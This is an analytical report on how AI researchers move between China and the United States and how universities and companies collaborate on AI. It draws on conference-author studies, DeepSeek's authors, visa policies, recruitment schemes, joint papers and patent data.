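Some Chinese AI companies recruit straight from universities. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the team behind its V2 model consisted largely of new graduates from top universities, fourth- and fifth-year doctoral students on internships, and people who had graduated only a few years earlier.

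## How researchers move between China and the United States

Most of the Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there. But a growing share of China's new researchers never leave, and by 2025 more authors at the largest AI conference worked in China than in the United States. Since 2018, the US government has made it harder for Chinese scientists to study and work in the country, while China has offered money, housing and visas to attract researchers from abroad.

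### Three ways to track researchers

To study AI talent, analysts often choose a conference and record where each author took a first degree and where they work now. They count anyone with a first degree from a university in China as a Chinese-origin researcher. MacroPolo (2019), a US think tank that has since closed, did this for the 2018 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference. The result depended on who counted as a top researcher. Chinese-origin researchers made up about 9% of authors whose papers were selected for talks, but about 25% of a broader group.

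Conference studies miss people who don't publish, including many at US companies that keep their research secret. The Economist pointed out in March 2026 that Chinese academics also have an extra incentive to submit papers, which they often need for promotion. Counts based on NeurIPS papers therefore probably understate how many top researchers work in the United States.

Other analysts search databases of papers for changes in authors' affiliations. If an author lists Stanford in 2020 and Tsinghua in 2022, the analysts record a move to China. This method can cover a million scientists over decades, but it misses people who stop publishing when they join a company and students who go home without publishing abroad. It can also date a move a year or two late.

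Government visa records and graduate surveys cover people who never write a paper, but they rarely separate AI from other fields, and a visa approval does not show how long someone stays. Surveys about people's plans are even less reliable. Although 61% of Chinese scientists and engineers in one US survey were considering leaving the country in the winter of 2021–22, according to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, far fewer have left.

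A study's method can greatly affect how it counts researchers, as the careers of two leading AI researchers show. Kaiming He took a first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, Kaiming He helped invent ResNet, a design that makes very deep neural networks easier to train, and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). A conference study would count Kaiming He as a Chinese-origin researcher in the United States, but a survey of people with US doctorates would not include him. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took a first degree at Princeton, so a conference study would count Li as American.

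### Where the authors of leading AI papers work

MacroPolo studied 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and repeated the study for 2022. Between the two studies, the share of authors at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28% (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*).

Two newer studies cover NeurIPS 2025. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers, which had almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 authors for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. The Carnegie figures below come from 凤凰网 and from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

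| NeurIPS authors | First degree from China | Work in the US | Work in China | Share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | Nearly half | 42% | 28% | 58% |
| 2022, Carnegie | – | 46% | 27% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 32% | 37% | 68% |
| 2025, Carnegie | Nearly 60% | 34% | 41% | 69% |

The two 2025 studies disagree about how many authors took their first degree in China. Each covers thousands of authors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The analysts probably treated missing CVs or co-authors differently. MacroPolo estimates that 42% of authors worked in the United States in 2022, while Carnegie estimates 46%. Carnegie's later figure is 34%, so measuring the decline from MacroPolo's 42% would understate it.

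Nearly all the authors who work in China also took their first degree there. In Carnegie's figures, nearly 60% of authors took their first degree in China, and 69% of those work there. They make up about 41% of all authors, which equals the total share working in China, so almost none of the authors working there can be foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

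China's share grew mainly because more of its graduates stayed, although more also returned. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese-origin authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2019 and 28% by 2025. By a rough calculation that assumes everyone with a graduate degree from China works there, about 28 of every 100 Chinese-origin authors in 2019 had stayed for graduate school and 9 had gone abroad and returned. In 2025, about 56 had stayed and 12 had returned.

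### How many settled researchers have left the United States

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025. Eighty-seven still worked or studied at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

If the same proportion left each year, the annual loss was about 2.3%, which compounds to 13% over six years. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the six-year stay rate is wide, running from 79% to 92%, or an annual loss of 1.3% to 3.9%. The study also compares only two dates, so it would count someone who spent three years in Beijing and came back as having stayed. It ends in 2025, too early to show the effect of most of the second Trump administration's policies.

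Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company researchers worked for seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Some of the ten who went to China had far more influence than others, which a simple count doesn't show. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023, Yang returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which later released the Kimi models. Many US start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models, so the United States has also gained some benefit from Yang's work.

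Surveys of doctoral graduates show a similar pattern across science as a whole. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that 83% of those who graduated in 2017–2019 were still there in 2023. This later group left at a rate of nearly 4% a year, slightly faster than Carnegie's 100 AI researchers. But many of the AI researchers already had permanent jobs in 2019, and new graduates are more likely to move.

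Most Chinese students abroad take a bachelor's or master's degree and then go home, while those who take a US doctorate usually stay. China's education ministry reported an overall return rate of 82.5% for 2019, when 703,500 students left to study abroad and 580,300 returned. That rate compares the people returning in one year with a different group leaving in the same year, so it does not measure a student's chance of returning. The ministry has not published these figures since 2020.

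The Economist's finding that 28% had returned to China is also compatible with Carnegie's finding that 87% had stayed in the United States. Carnegie followed people who were in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's group includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries, such as Britain. The Economist's group also leaves out people who stopped publishing after joining secretive US companies, which makes returning look more common than it is.

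### What DeepSeek's authors can show

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University examined the careers of everyone who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Their first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covered five papers. In June 2026, they extended it to seven papers and 356 authors in the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. They could trace the affiliations of 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions.

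The share of authors who had spent their careers in China would be 65% if all 85 untraced authors had done so, and 41% if none had. Either way, DeepSeek recruited a large part of its research staff without relying on foreign universities.

Johnston and Zegart studied papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that 70.3% of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Because the sample came from a Chinese company, this figure can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers return after going abroad. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States and 100 return. DeepSeek hires 20 of those who return, and five of those who stayed also contribute to its papers. A study of these papers would find that 80% of the authors who had moved ended up in China, although only 10% of the original 1,000 did. A study of Google's papers would instead underestimate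 the share who return.

For the same reason, the return of most of the 13 authors with five or more years in the United States is weak evidence about long-term residents in general. The data on DeepSeek's authors are better evidence of what the company gained from returnees. The 80 authors who had ever had a US affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But citations also depend on an author's age and number of co-authors, so US experience may not be the cause.

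The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's best-known model, held a foreign degree. Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers they studied had exclusively Chinese affiliations. The two counts may cover different people, and a researcher can have a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree. In Johnston and Zegart's first study, 24% of contributors had US ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the country.

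### Why high retention can hide a fall in arrivals

A country can keep nearly all its foreign researchers and still end up with fewer of them if too few new ones arrive. If 1,000 Chinese AI researchers lived in the United States and 2.3% left in a year, the total would grow by 37 with 60 arrivals but shrink by eight with 15. In both cases 977 of the original 1,000 would remain, so a study that followed only that group would show the same stay rate.

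Several sources suggest that arrivals have fallen. The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and Simon's figures imply about 266,000 in 2024–25. Nearly a quarter of them studied mathematics or computer science. Many were undergraduates who would never have become AI researchers, but some would have gone on to doctorates. Foreign applications to US doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 also fell.

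Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI specialists from their papers, models and other published work. But Zeki covers only specialists outside China, so the figure is a poor measure of movement from China. It may equally reflect fewer arrivals from India, Canada and Europe.

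Stanford HAI's mobility chart also shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The 12-month average for the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall steeply without a similar fall in arrivals. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 870 leave, the net gain is 130. If departures then rise by 12% while arrivals stay the same, the gain falls by 80%, to 26.

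The data exclude China, so they also cannot support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. Zeki's US total is almost 16 times Digital Science's, so the two companies must define AI talent very differently.

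The number of Chinese researchers coming to the United States can grow even if a smaller share of them come. Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 11% in 2025. But the conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a figure of 5,290 for 2025. Unless papers had far fewer authors in 2025, the number of these researchers more than doubled. Many of them had arrived years earlier, since a US doctorate takes almost six years. A fall in arrivals in 2025 will therefore not have its full effect on US research until around 2030.

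The United States still depends heavily on researchers educated in China. In 2025, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at US institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States. Researchers educated in China also work at the companies that publish least. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, although the list included designers and managers as well as researchers.

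### What returning scientists do for their colleagues

The best evidence on what returnees contribute comes from sciences other than AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, who studied more than 600,000 papers from leading journals between 2003 and 2022, mostly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They identified Chinese scientists by their names and counted those whose address moved from abroad to China as returnees. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half came from the United States.

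Ru and colleagues then studied local scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time. To avoid measuring the general benefit of foreign contacts, they chose scientists who already had co-authors outside China. These scientists' citation-based quality score rose by about 8% in the year of the joint paper and by about 15% three years later. Scientists who had never worked with a returnee also seemed to benefit. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% higher quality score among such scientists.

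The evidence from co-authors is stronger than the 17% figure. A university that is already improving may attract returnees and also produce better work for other reasons, such as a larger budget. Ru and colleagues controlled for each institution's earlier strength, but they could not rule this out completely. The co-author evidence also has a weakness, because returnees may have chosen to work with people who were about to become more successful anyway.

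The results may not apply to AI, since the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences. AI researchers share much of their work online, often with code, so a returnee might add less than a chemist who brings home a difficult laboratory technique. But companies keep many details of frontier training secret, and a returnee from one of them might add much more. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries most about knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which research questions are worth asking.

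### US restrictions since 2018

In 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undeclared funding or links with Chinese institutions. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan, and several prominent cases collapsed. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt the US government had racially profiled them.

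About 1,235 Chinese scientists a year moved back from the United States between 2018 and 2021, compared with an average of 350 a year between 2000 and 2017. In total, 11,259 returned over the whole period, 4,940 of them in the last four years. The China Initiative probably contributed to the increase, but returns had already been rising, and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States had grown too. The pandemic also disrupted travel and jobs after early 2020.

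Student visas have been uncertain for just as long. Long delays began in 2018, when officials also discussed banning Chinese students altogether. In 2020, President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to China's military research system. That order was still in force in November 2026, when Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post. In May 2025, the State Department announced that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas. That August, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice as many as were then enrolled.

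Members of Congress have also put direct pressure on universities. Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after members asked it to document its researchers' links with Chinese institutions. Students whose offers are withdrawn cannot appeal to a visa officer, and the case may discourage others from applying. The two governments also narrowed their scientific cooperation in 2024, when they renewed their science agreement for five years but left out AI, quantum technology and semiconductors.

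In September 2025, Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for the H-1B visa, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. Guidance in October exempted most people already in the country who were changing from another visa, such as a student visa, so the fee falls mainly on new arrivals. It is a small cost for a company that pays a senior AI researcher millions of dollars. But if the Michigan professor hired a postdoctoral researcher from Hangzhou on an H-1B visa, the fee would equal a sixth of the $600,000 grant.

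### How China recruits researchers and limits their travel

China's government started the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to recruit scientists from abroad, and added a version for younger researchers in 2011. Cities have their own schemes, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan. The newer Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000 at the market exchange rate, or $200,000 at purchasing power parity), along with research grants and help with housing.

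Chinese companies offer researchers another reason to return. Lee said that pay packages in Silicon Valley were often two or three times as large as those at China's big technology firms, but that Chinese firms were catching up. If Lee compared pay at market exchange rates, the gap would be much smaller at purchasing power parity. Researchers can also now work on frontier models in China, which few could do ten years ago. Returnees told The Economist about fierce competition and long hours, but on balance they preferred the job market, the interesting work and being close to family. Other returnees give up some of their foreign collaborators and face political and bureaucratic limits on academic work.

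In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers. It allows repeated visits and long stays, and applicants do not need an employer or other sponsor in China. The visa could help Chinese-born researchers who have become US citizens, who need a visa because China does not recognise dual nationality. A year later, there was little sign that it had brought many other foreigners into Chinese AI. Recruitment schemes have been much better at attracting people who already speak Chinese and have family in China.

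China also appears to restrict travel by some of its own AI staff. In early 2025, US news outlets reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. These limits probably affect too few people to explain why most Chinese graduates now stay in China. They could do more to reduce exchanges of unpublished knowledge, because the people affected know how the best Chinese models work.

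Restrictions on both sides may also affect some groups more than others. Li, an analyst at a Singapore school of international studies, expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders because they have the money and contacts. Students and mid-career engineers may find it harder. In ChinaTechNews's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li predicts that published work will still circulate but "the tacit layer" will stop moving.

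### Weighing security against lost talent

Supporters of restrictions on security grounds argue that some researchers take valuable knowledge back to a rival government. Simon, who opposes broad restrictions, accepts that theft of intellectual property, illegal technology transfer and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. Legal returns can also hurt the United States. Yang broke no rule by founding Moonshot, but US companies now compete with a firm whose founder trained at an American university.

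Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States, however, end up helping American institutions. In Carnegie's sample, about nine stayed for every one who went to China. If that ratio still held, a ban on Chinese researchers would benefit the United States only if each returnee did about nine times as much harm as each researcher who stayed did good. At The Economist's newer return rate of 28%, the harm would have to be between two and three times the good. The argument for openness is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, though these ratios exclude the work that returnees did for US laboratories before they left.

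A ban would not remove the excluded researchers from the competition, either. Most would probably do their doctorates in China or another country and work there, with less American training but also without contributing to American research. If the main danger is military, the loss to American research matters less and comparing numbers of researchers does not help, because one person with access to a weapons project could do more damage than any number of published papers could repair.

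Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, proposes keeping most research open and protecting a few sensitive areas. This seems sensible for students, who know no American secrets when they arrive and mostly work on results that their professors will publish. Staff at frontier companies pose a greater risk because they know unpublished training methods. Controls on access inside those companies would protect such methods without turning away thousands of students. But today's student may be a company's employee in five years, and general AI methods have both civilian and military uses, so officials cannot easily decide what to protect.

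Lifting restrictions would not restore the situation of 2019. China now has better universities and more attractive AI companies, so many students would stay even if visas were easy to get. US universities, which have been cutting doctoral places, would also need money for the students who did come.

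## How universities and companies work together

In both China and the United States, university research reaches companies through joint papers, student internships, professors who also work for companies, paid research projects, licences and start-ups. Chinese universities get a much larger share of their research money from companies than American universities do, and they rank much higher among their country's owners of AI patents. It is less certain whether they also work more closely with companies.

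### Joint papers

A joint paper has at least one author at a university and one at a company. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, counted such papers at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Publication databases often leave out conference papers or their authors' employers, so they took the employers from the PDFs of 20,549 papers. They found 1,919 joint papers, about 9% of the total. The share began to rise around 2017 and peaked around 2020.

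Chinese universities wrote most of these papers. Zhejiang University came first with 321, followed by Tsinghua with 303 and Peking University with 265. Carnegie Mellon, the only US university in the top ten, had 119. Yamauchi and Katsurai concluded that China produces far more joint papers than any other country. An earlier study by Zhou, Tijssen and Leydesdorff found US universities more active, but it covered all the sciences in 2009–2012, before most of the growth in AI, so both findings could be correct.

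Yamauchi and Katsurai inferred China's lead from rankings of institutions and gave no national totals. They also counted Nanyang Technological University as Chinese, although it is in Singapore. A bigger problem is that the company laboratory with the most joint papers, Microsoft Research Asia, is in Beijing but belongs to a US company.

| Joint papers of the ten leading company laboratories | China | United States |
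|---|---|---|
| By location of the laboratory | 1,522 | 583 |
| By nationality of the owner | 910 | 1,195 |

Some papers appear more than once in these sums because they have authors from several companies. Google and Meta prefer other conferences, such as NeurIPS, so the table probably understates the US figures. The study is good evidence that Chinese universities often write papers with companies, but much of that work was with Microsoft.

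*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with company authors at five AI conferences had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, Alibaba's joint papers fell from 137 in 2021 to 61 in 2023. A likely cause is that companies are becoming more secretive about commercially valuable methods.

### Who publishes AI research

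Stanford HAI sorted the AI publications of 2024 by the type of organisation the authors worked for.

| AI publications, 2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Companies | 24.5% | 18.0% |
| Government and non-profit organisations | 24.7% | 27.3% |

Universities publish about half of the AI research in each country. Government institutions account for 25.1% in China, about twice their share in the United States or more. These figures cover only publications in English and exclude those whose authors' employers are unknown. That second exclusion is large, since about 39% of the world's AI publications in 2024 had no known country.

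Publication counts are also a poor measure of influence. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so it must have written at least one of them with a partner outside industry.

### Internships and shared posts

US doctoral students in AI often spend a summer at a company. The student in Michigan, for example, could use an internship to test the memory-saving method on far more chips than the university has. The company would probably own any improvements made there and could decide whether the student may publish them.

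Internships in China often last longer than in the United States, because students can work at a company in the same city while they continue their degree. Microsoft Research Asia has trained students from Chinese universities since it opened in 1998 and runs joint doctoral programmes with several of them. Alibaba's closest academic partner is Zhejiang University, and both are in Hangzhou.

Interns often list both their university and the company on their papers, so counts of joint papers partly measure internships. About 80% of the joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI have a first author from a university. The first author usually does most of the writing, so this share is consistent with students working with company supervisors.

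Professors can also hold a company post alongside their university one. US universities commonly let them spend about one day a week on outside work, or take a year or two of leave. China's government has allowed university staff to leave for up to three years to start a company without losing their posts. Such arrangements keep professors available to students but create conflicts of interest. A professor who owns shares in a start-up may give students problems that the start-up needs solved, even if other problems would make better theses.

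### Sponsored research and joint laboratories

Companies paid for about 5% of US university R&D in fiscal year 2024. In China, their share has been around 30% for years. Much of the Chinese money pays for contract work on specific technical problems, such as improving a factory's inspection system. Chinese universities therefore do more paid work for companies, but not necessarily more joint basic research.

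Some universities and companies set up joint laboratories for longer projects. In 2017, IBM promised $240 million over ten years for a joint AI laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2025, a joint laboratory of ByteDance and Tsinghua University in China published DAPO, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The laboratory also released the code and data, so other companies and universities could use the method.

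Since 1973, NSF has supported a different model, the Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers, in which several companies and government agencies pay membership fees and jointly choose research projects. NSF pays for administration, and at least 90% of the fees must go to the direct costs of research. If ten members each paid $60,000, at least $540,000 of the $600,000 would go to the projects, compared with about $408,000 of the Michigan grant. Members share the results with their competitors, so they have little reason to propose work they hope will give them an advantage.

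More than 2,000 students a year do research at these centres. According to NSF, about 30% take a job with a member company when they finish their training. The centres are a useful way for companies to recruit, but the figure covers all fields and has no comparison group, and some of the students would have joined the same companies anyway. Because many of the 2,000 are still in training, the figure does not imply 600 hires a year. NSF has stopped accepting proposals for new centres and expected to publish a new call in late 2026, if it had the money.

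China's government arranges partnerships on a larger scale. In October 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the regulator of state-owned companies signed a record number of contracts, according to China Daily's *SOEs to strengthen scientific innovation* (2026). *China to boost academic tech commercialization* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials are also setting up regional centres to help universities find commercial uses for their research. It will take years to find out how many of these contracts and centres lead to products that people buy.

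### Who owns a university invention

Until 1980, the US government usually owned the inventions it had paid for, and companies used few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities keep ownership of inventions they made with government funding. Universities must report each invention to the funding agency, try to patent those they keep, and share any income with the inventors. The government can use the inventions for free. It can also force the owner to license an invention to others in some cases, such as when the owner makes no effort to bring it into use.

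China adopted a similar rule in 2007. A university normally owns what its staff invent at work, even when the government funds the work. But officials treated university patents as state property, so managers feared punishment if they sold one too cheaply. In 2015, the government revised its Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements. Universities can now license or sell most inventions without government approval and keep the income.

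| Government-funded university inventions | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usual owner | University | University |
| Inventors' share of net licence income | Set by each university, often about a third | At least half |
| Recent change | Government considered claiming part of the income (2025) | Trial of ownership by researchers (from 2020) |

Stanford deducts 15% of licence income for its licensing office and gives inventors a third of the rest. From $1 million of licence income, its inventors would receive about $283,000, before any other costs, while Chinese inventors would receive at least $500,000. A trial that began in 2020 also allowed 40 Chinese institutions to give researchers joint ownership of an invention, or the right to use it for at least ten years.

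In a 2022 survey, China's patent office found that only 3.9% of universities' invention patents had led to production, compared with 48.1% of companies'. Some gap is normal because universities everywhere work on earlier-stage ideas, but Chinese universities also had reasons to patent inventions they never expected to sell.

US universities now face more uncertainty over patents and income from federally funded research. In August 2025, the Commerce Department threatened to use the Bayh-Dole Act to take control of Harvard patents. A month later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the government should receive half of the income from university inventions it had funded. This would leave less money for inventors and for the university offices that find companies to license their inventions.

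Ownership often matters less in AI than in medicine, because researchers publish so many methods and so much code. The Michigan professor could still apply for a US patent within a year of publishing the memory-saving method, whereas a professor in Hangzhou would generally have to apply for a Chinese patent before publishing. Either way, few companies would wait for a licence if they could find a slightly different method that the patent did not cover. The best-known exception is Stanford's patent on the ranking method behind Google's search engine. Stanford licensed it to Google for shares that it later sold for $336 million.

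### Databricks and Zhipu AI

The company Databricks grew out of AMPLab, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied how to process very large datasets. NSF, DARPA and companies including Google and Amazon paid for its work. In 2009, a doctoral student, Matei Zaharia, began developing Spark, a program that spreads a calculation over many computers. Because Spark keeps data in the computers' working memory between steps, it is much faster than older programs at machine learning, which often uses the same data many times.

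The Berkeley group released Spark's code for free in 2010. Three years later, Zaharia and six others from the laboratory founded Databricks, which sells an easier way to run Spark and other data tools. One of them, Ion Stoica, remained a Berkeley professor. Since anyone could use Spark, the company's advantage came from employing the people who knew the program best rather than from an exclusive licence.

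Databricks later moved into language models. In 2023, it paid $1.3 billion for MosaicML, which helped customers train their own models, and in 2024 it released an open-weight model, DBRX. Investors valued Databricks at $134 billion in December 2025. Its main contribution to AI is the software that other organisations use to prepare their data, since it is not one of the leading developers of frontier models.

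Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came from a Tsinghua University group that worked on organising knowledge for computers. In 2006, the group launched AMiner, a search system for scientific papers and their authors. Members of the group founded Zhipu in 2019. Tang Jie, the professor behind AMiner, stayed at Tsinghua while advising the company. He also led the Wu Dao project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

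Tsinghua and Zhipu researchers developed the GLM language models together. In 2022 they released GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, and in 2023 they released a smaller chatbot that people could run on their own computers. Zhipu raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and several local governments. It lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million, because training models cost far more than its customers paid. In January 2026, it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong.

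Both companies gave away important technology and kept close ties with their universities. Zhipu needed much more money before it had a profitable product, and local governments provided some of it. Its links with the state also led the US government to restrict exports to it in January 2025, saying that Zhipu helped to modernise China's military.

These two companies show that a start-up can take a whole research group's experience to market, but they are among the most successful university start-ups in AI, so they cannot show how often such companies succeed. Established companies and universities less often build models together. Stanford HAI counted five notable models from such partnerships in 2025, compared with 87 from companies alone.

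### What patents can show

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents from their text. In 2023, the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 AI patents and the US office granted 48,197. Five of the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents are universities, including Zhejiang and Tsinghua. The ten largest owners of US AI patents are all companies, and five of them are Japanese or South Korean, since the US office also grants patents to foreigners.

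Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions, so Fang and colleagues used citations to study how knowledge moves. Companies own many more patents than universities and would receive more citations even if citations were random. To correct for this, they divided each group's share of citations by its share of patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1. With two groups, a score of 0.5 means no preference for either.

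US academic patents score 0.90 for citing other academic patents and 0.10 for citing company patents. This shows a strong tendency to cite academic patents, but the scores are not shares of citations. If universities owned 5% of all patents, for example, a score of 0.90 would mean that 32% of citations went to academic patents.

Chinese academic patents score 0.60 for citing other academic patents, 0.17 for citing private companies' patents and 0.23 for citing state-owned companies' patents. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese universities exchange more knowledge with companies than US universities do. However, the difference looks larger because the Chinese scores are split between three groups and the US scores between two. Combining private and state-owned companies gives a fairer comparison, although the exact Chinese scores then depend on how many patents each kind of company owns.

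| Score for citing academic patents | United States | China, with companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Academic patents | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Private companies' patents | 0.48 (all companies) | 0.31–0.40 |
| State-owned companies' patents | – | 0.32–0.46 |

Chinese academic inventors cite companies more readily than US academic inventors do, but US companies cite academic patents more readily than Chinese companies do. Because US companies use academic inventions, Fang and colleagues' comparison of US universities to an "ivory tower" applies only to what the universities' own patents cite.

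Patent citations are also an imperfect record of what inventors learned. Examiners add many of them, so an inventor may never have seen the cited patent. AI engineers learn mostly from papers, code and colleagues, and none of these appear in this comparison. A company that keeps a training method secret does not patent it.

Chinese patent counts also reflect incentives that encouraged applications for inventions of little value. For years, local governments paid people to apply for patents, and universities considered patent numbers in promotions. In 2021, the patent office ordered subsidies for applications to end that year and all subsidies for granted patents to end by 2025. The government still sets numerical targets, but now for patents it classes as high-value. It aims to have at least 22 of these per 10,000 people within five years, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at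 improving innovation* (2026).

Fang and colleagues tested whether Chinese AI patents have real value by measuring how companies' share prices moved when a patent became public. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both China and the United States. This suggests that listed Chinese companies' AI patents are not merely a way to collect subsidies. The test doesn't cover university patents, because universities have no share price.

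### Professors who leave for companies

Most new AI doctoral graduates in North America now go into industry, and companies also hire professors. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. The number leaving each year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 over the period, more than any other company.

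The departures could harm students who would have learned from these professors. To test this, Gofman and Jin studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups. They compared changes within each university over time, so a permanent advantage such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley would not distort the results.

When a university lost more tenured professors than usual (by one standard deviation), nearly 5% fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI start-ups. Those who did raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million. The drop in founders was larger at the ten leading computer science departments and when the university lost professors of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no such decline, so a general problem at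 the university probably doesn't explain the drop.

After considering other explanations, Gofman and Jin were left with the explanation that students had learned less about AI. The best students did not seem to have gone elsewhere, since universities that lost professors still attracted as many new doctoral students who won prestigious AI fellowships. The results also did not fit the idea that departing professors had hired the students who would otherwise have become founders.

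This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot prove it, because professors do not leave at random. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, which is odd because some students would have lost a supervisor in the middle of their research. Gofman and Jin argue that those students had already learned something from the professor. The LinkedIn search also missed some departures. In a check of four universities, it found 71% of the AI professors on average.

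The effect on the number of founders is small in absolute terms. The average university in the study produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall would mean one fewer founder every 30 years. Leading departments would lose more. The study did not measure what the professors achieved at companies, which could outweigh the loss to start-ups.

Newer evidence confirms that AI researchers have continued to leave universities for industry, but there is less evidence on how this affects students. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Jurowetzki and colleagues that documents these moves. Some researchers go the other way, such as Kaiming He, who left Meta for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. Founders can now build products on other companies' models, so they may need less specialised knowledge than those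 in Gofman and Jin's study. None of this work measures the effect on students in China.

### Does company money narrow research?

Some researchers worry that companies draw universities towards a few commercially useful topics. For example, a company that sells language models has good reason to fund research that improves them. Professors who want its money, data or compute may choose projects that suit it, and students may do the same to improve their chances of getting a job. An approach to AI with no obvious product could then receive little attention for years, even if it would eventually have worked better.

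*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies that found AI researchers, especially those who work at or with companies, increasingly concentrate on a limited set of tasks and methods. Zhao and colleagues found that university and company papers on language processing also became more alike between 2000 and 2022, most of all after major technical changes. They compared the methods, tools and datasets named in the papers, as well as the general meaning of the text.

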